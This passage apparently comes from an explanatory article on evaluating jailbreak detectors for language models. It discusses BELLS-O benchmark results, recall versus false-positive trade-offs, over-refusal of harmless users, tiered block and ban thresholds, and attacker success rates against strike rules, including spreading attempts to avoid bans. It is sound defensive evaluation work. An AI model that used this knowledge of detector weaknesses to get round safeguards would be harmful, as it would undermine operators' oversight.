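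Bans also affect harmless users who send many prompts. At the middle threshold, someone who sends 1,000 harmless prompts can expect ten false flags and has a 99.7% chance of receiving at least three. Even at the strict threshold, the chance is 8.0%. If the operator resets the count after every 20 prompts, these chances fall to about 4.9% and 0.006%, but attackers could then spread out their attempts to avoid a ban. The calculation assumes that false positives fall on users at random, but they would probably affect the same novelists, chemists and security researchers repeatedly, so more of these users would lose their accounts.

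### Misses and false positives in BELLS-O

Waibl and colleagues built BELLS-O to compare detectors on several measures, including recall, false positive rate, speed and price. It covers 33 systems from 17 developers. Of these, they tested five dedicated detectors and 14 general-purpose language models on jailbreaks, asking the language models whether each prompt was harmful. The test had 17,104 attacks and 1,945 harmless prompts. Nearly all the harmless prompts used the same kinds of wrappers as the attacks. They label prompts by intent, so flagging a harmless request because of its wrapper counts as a false positive.

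Lakera Guard had the highest recall, 95.3%, and also the highest FPR, 81.9%. Flagging 82% of prompts at random would have caught 82% of attacks, so Lakera Guard's recall was only about 13 percentage points better than chance. Its FPR was 20.3% on plain harmless requests from another part of the benchmark. An operator who labels prompts by form would count many of the flags behind the 81.9% as correct.

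The dedicated detectors had a median false positive rate of 50.4%, compared with 14.2% for the general-purpose models. The general-purpose models also had higher median recall on three of the four attack datasets, but they were slower, and the closed frontier models cost far more to run.

Median recall on the ASCII Art attack family was 11.6% across all 19 systems, and only two systems caught more than half of the samples. PIGuard caught 90% but also flagged 88% of harmless prompts in the same format. LLM Guard had 100% recall because it flagged every prompt in that format, harmful or not.

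Newer or larger models mostly reduced false positives rather than missed attacks. The false positive rate (FPR) fell in five of six comparisons within model families, and in three of those five, recall fell too. From Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, FPR fell from 25.6% to 14.4%, while recall hardly changed (76.6% and 77.7%). The exception was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which had a higher FPR than the smaller gpt-oss-20b but also much higher recall (88.2% against 67.3%).

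Some of Claude's false positives came from Anthropic's safety filter, which stopped the request before the model gave a verdict. The researchers counted these stops as flags. Excluding them would lower the false positive rate to 3.5% for Sonnet 4.6 and 14.2% for Sonnet 4.5.

When recall and FPR fall together, the newer model may simply have a stricter standard for flagging, which is similar to a higher threshold. Waibl and colleagues asked each general-purpose model for a yes-or-no answer, so each has only one operating point, and the results don't show what recall the older model would have at the newer one's FPR. Rewording the prompt can shift the operating point. With a longer prompt, Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on plain requests rose from 74.5% to 84.5%, but GPT-5.2's fell from 93.9% to 86.1%.

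The benchmark's jailbreak results also come from a single run, with no multi-turn attacks, adaptive attackers or real traffic. The newest OpenAI model in the benchmark, GPT-5.4, dates from March 2026.

### Choosing between two operating points

GPT-5.2 had a recall of 90.5% and a false positive rate of 15.9%, while GPT-5.4 had 86.4% and 12.5%. Neither is better on both measures, so the choice depends on how harmful a missed attack is relative to a false positive. The table applies the published rates to a million prompts, 1,000 of them attacks, and adds two other systems.

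| Detector | Recall | FPR | Attacks missed | Harmless prompts flagged | Price per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 95.3% | 81.9% | 47 | 818,181 | free tier |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5% | 15.9% | 95 | 158,841 | $1.05 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.4% | 12.5% | 136 | 124,875 | $0.94 |
| GPT-5 mini | 81.5% | 7.6% | 185 | 75,924 | $0.11 |

GPT-5.2 catches 41 more attacks than GPT-5.4 but flags 33,966 more harmless prompts, so it is the better choice only if missing an attack does more harm than about 830 false positives. If 1% of prompts were attacks, that number would be about 82.

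Comparing only these two models could still lead to a poor choice. GPT-5.2 is better overall than GPT-5 mini if a miss is more than about 920 times as bad as a false positive, while GPT-5.4 beats GPT-5 mini only above a ratio of 999. At any ratio, either GPT-5 mini or GPT-5.2 is at least slightly better than GPT-5.4. The margin is too small to be reliable, but GPT-5 mini also costs about a ninth as much to run. On these figures, Lakera Guard would never be the best choice, because GPT-5.2 is better below a ratio of about 8,800 and flagging every prompt is better above it.

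The break-even ratio of 830 is very uncertain. The 95% intervals for the two FPRs overlap, at 13.6% to 18.2% for GPT-5.2 and 10.4% to 14.7% for GPT-5.4. If the errors are independent, the difference of 3.4 percentage points could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 6.5, which gives a break-even ratio between roughly 60 and 1,600.

The break-even ratio also depends on the mix of attacks. GPT-5.2's recall was 10.6 percentage points higher than GPT-5.4's on jailbreaks collected from real users, but only 1.0 point higher on attacks the researchers generated. With the same difference in FPR, the break-even ratio would be about 320 for the first set and 3,400 for the second.

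The mix of harmless prompts matters even more, because most real users don't put their requests into jailbreak wrappers. GPT-5.2's FPR was 0.3% on 300 plain harmless requests, but the researchers did not run GPT-5.4 on them. Suppose 2% of an operator's harmless prompts look like jailbreaks and the two models have the same FPR on the rest. The break-even ratio then falls from 830 to about 17. If GPT-5.2 also flagged 0.2 percentage points more of the ordinary prompts than GPT-5.4, the ratio would be about 64. A test of 300 prompts is far too small to detect such a difference, so an operator choosing between these models should first run both on a large sample of its own harmless traffic.

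### When to put recall first

Some security researchers argue that missed attacks should carry more weight than false positives because they do more damage. *Intrusion Detection Using Cost-Sensitive Classification* (2008) assumes that a false alarm is substantially less serious than an undetected intrusion, and recommends minimising expected cost instead of the number of errors. The argument is strongest for jailbreaks that could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon, because a mass-casualty attack is irreversible, while a wrongly refused user can rephrase the question or look elsewhere.

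The most dangerous requests are probably among the rarest. If one prompt in 100,000 were such an attack, moving from the strict to the middle threshold would add about 3,000 false positives for each extra attack caught, and moving to the loose threshold would add about 112,000. A potential catastrophe can justify this many false positives only if a missed attack has a real chance of contributing to one. Without that condition, the same argument would justify blocking any question about chemistry.

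Favoring recall over precision is easier to justify when the detector covers a narrow subject, as Anthropic's 2025 classifiers did, because the extra refusals fall mainly on people who ask about that subject. A detector that covered every kind of misuse and flagged requests as readily would wrongly refuse many more users, and most of the attacks it stopped would be far less harmful.

### When to put a low FPR first

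A service with many users may reasonably start by setting a limit on false positives. Each wrongful refusal may deny a user useful help or send them to a service with weaker protection. Operators may also switch off a detector that annoys too many customers, reducing its recall to zero.

Limited review capacity is another reason to keep the FPR low. Suppose reviewers can check 2,000 flagged prompts from the million. At the strict threshold, they can check all 1,599 flagged prompts and find 600 attacks. The middle threshold catches more attacks but flags 10,890 prompts, and a random 2,000 of those would contain only about 165 attacks.

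If reviewers start with the highest scores instead, they find about 613 attacks at the middle threshold. The capacity limit is therefore a reason to rank the queue well, but doesn't by itself justify letting all the other flagged prompts through. Reviewers can't rank prompts by score if the detector returns only a verdict, so operators who rely on human review should prefer one that returns scores.

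Catching more attacks and avoiding false positives are both reasonable priorities in some settings. An operator who uses a single threshold for every subject and every response has to choose between them, even though the harm from an error varies greatly from case to case.

### Different responses at different thresholds

The harm from a false positive depends on what happens after the flag. Ulvila and Gaffney make this point about intrusion alarms, where the response can range from extra logging to disconnecting a system. A jailbreak detector can likewise trigger a log entry, a second check, a refusal or a ban. Logging a benign prompt does little harm, though it takes away some privacy, while wrongly banning a paying customer does a lot of harm.

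Milder responses can therefore start at lower scores. For the invented detector, an operator might divide the million prompts into four bands:

| Score band | Prompts | Attacks | Share that are attacks | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the strict threshold | 1,599 | 600 | 37.5% | Block and count towards a ban |
| Between strict and middle | 9,291 | 300 | 3.2% | Block |
| Between middle and loose | 89,990 | 80 | 0.09% | Log and send to a second detector |
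| Below the loose threshold | 899,120 | 20 | 0.002% | Allow, with random audits |

Blocking everything in the third band would produce about 1,124 false positives per attack caught. The operator could instead send these prompts to a second detector and block only those it flags. If that detector catches 95% of the attacks it receives and flags 2% of the harmless prompts, it would catch 76 attacks and block about 1,798 harmless prompts, or 24 per attack. If each check is counted as a thousandth as bad as a wrongful refusal, the total rises to the equivalent of only 25 false positives per attack. The cascade therefore makes it worth acting on scores far too weak to justify a refusal by themselves.

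Separate thresholds for blocking and banning also reduce the damage from false bans. If every block at the middle threshold counts towards a ban after three flags, an attacker with independent attempts succeeds 27.1% of the time, but almost every harmless user who sends 1,000 prompts loses the account. If only scores above the strict threshold count, each attack has a 10% chance of getting through, a 30% chance of being blocked without a strike and a 60% chance of earning one. The attacker's chance of success before the third strike is

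1 − (0.6 / 0.7)³ = 37.0%

The share of these harmless users who lose their accounts falls from 99.7% to 8.0%. That is still far too high, so the operator would need to let strikes expire or have a person review each ban.

Some detectors already provide more than two levels. Qwen3Guard can label a prompt safe, controversial or unsafe. Waibl and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter version had a recall of 94.9% on plain harmful requests when "controversial" counted as a flag and 82.3% when it did not. An operator could block the prompts labelled unsafe and send those labelled controversial to another detector or a reviewer.

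Each extra response adds a threshold, and the operator has to test how the whole system behaves with all of them in place.

### What an evaluation should report

An operator with different users and costs can reuse an evaluation only if it reports enough to recalculate these trade-offs. A useful report includes:

- **Labels.** The definition of an attack, what counts as one item, and how the evaluator scored refusals, timeouts and late flags.
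- **Counts.** All four outcomes at every threshold the operator might use, so that readers can calculate recall, FPR, precision and expected cost themselves.
- **Attacks.** Recall for each attack family, with confidence intervals, the number of samples and templates, the dates of the attacks and any overlap with the detector's training data.
- **Harmless prompts.** Separate FPRs for ordinary traffic and for prompts that resemble attacks, with the source and size of each sample.
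- **Threshold.** How the evaluator chose it and on which data, with results from data that played no part in the choice.
- **Expected precision.** Estimates over a range of base rates, with the source of any base rate the evaluator considers realistic.
- **Cost ratios.** The number of extra false positives per extra attack caught between neighbouring thresholds, or between competing detectors.
- **The whole system.** The share of attacks that pass every detector and the share that obtain a harmful answer, measured on the same samples.
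- **Persistent attackers.** The chance of success after several attempts, with the rules on bans and new accounts, and whether the attackers could learn from earlier flags.
- **Running costs.** Price, delay and the number of items sent to human reviewers.
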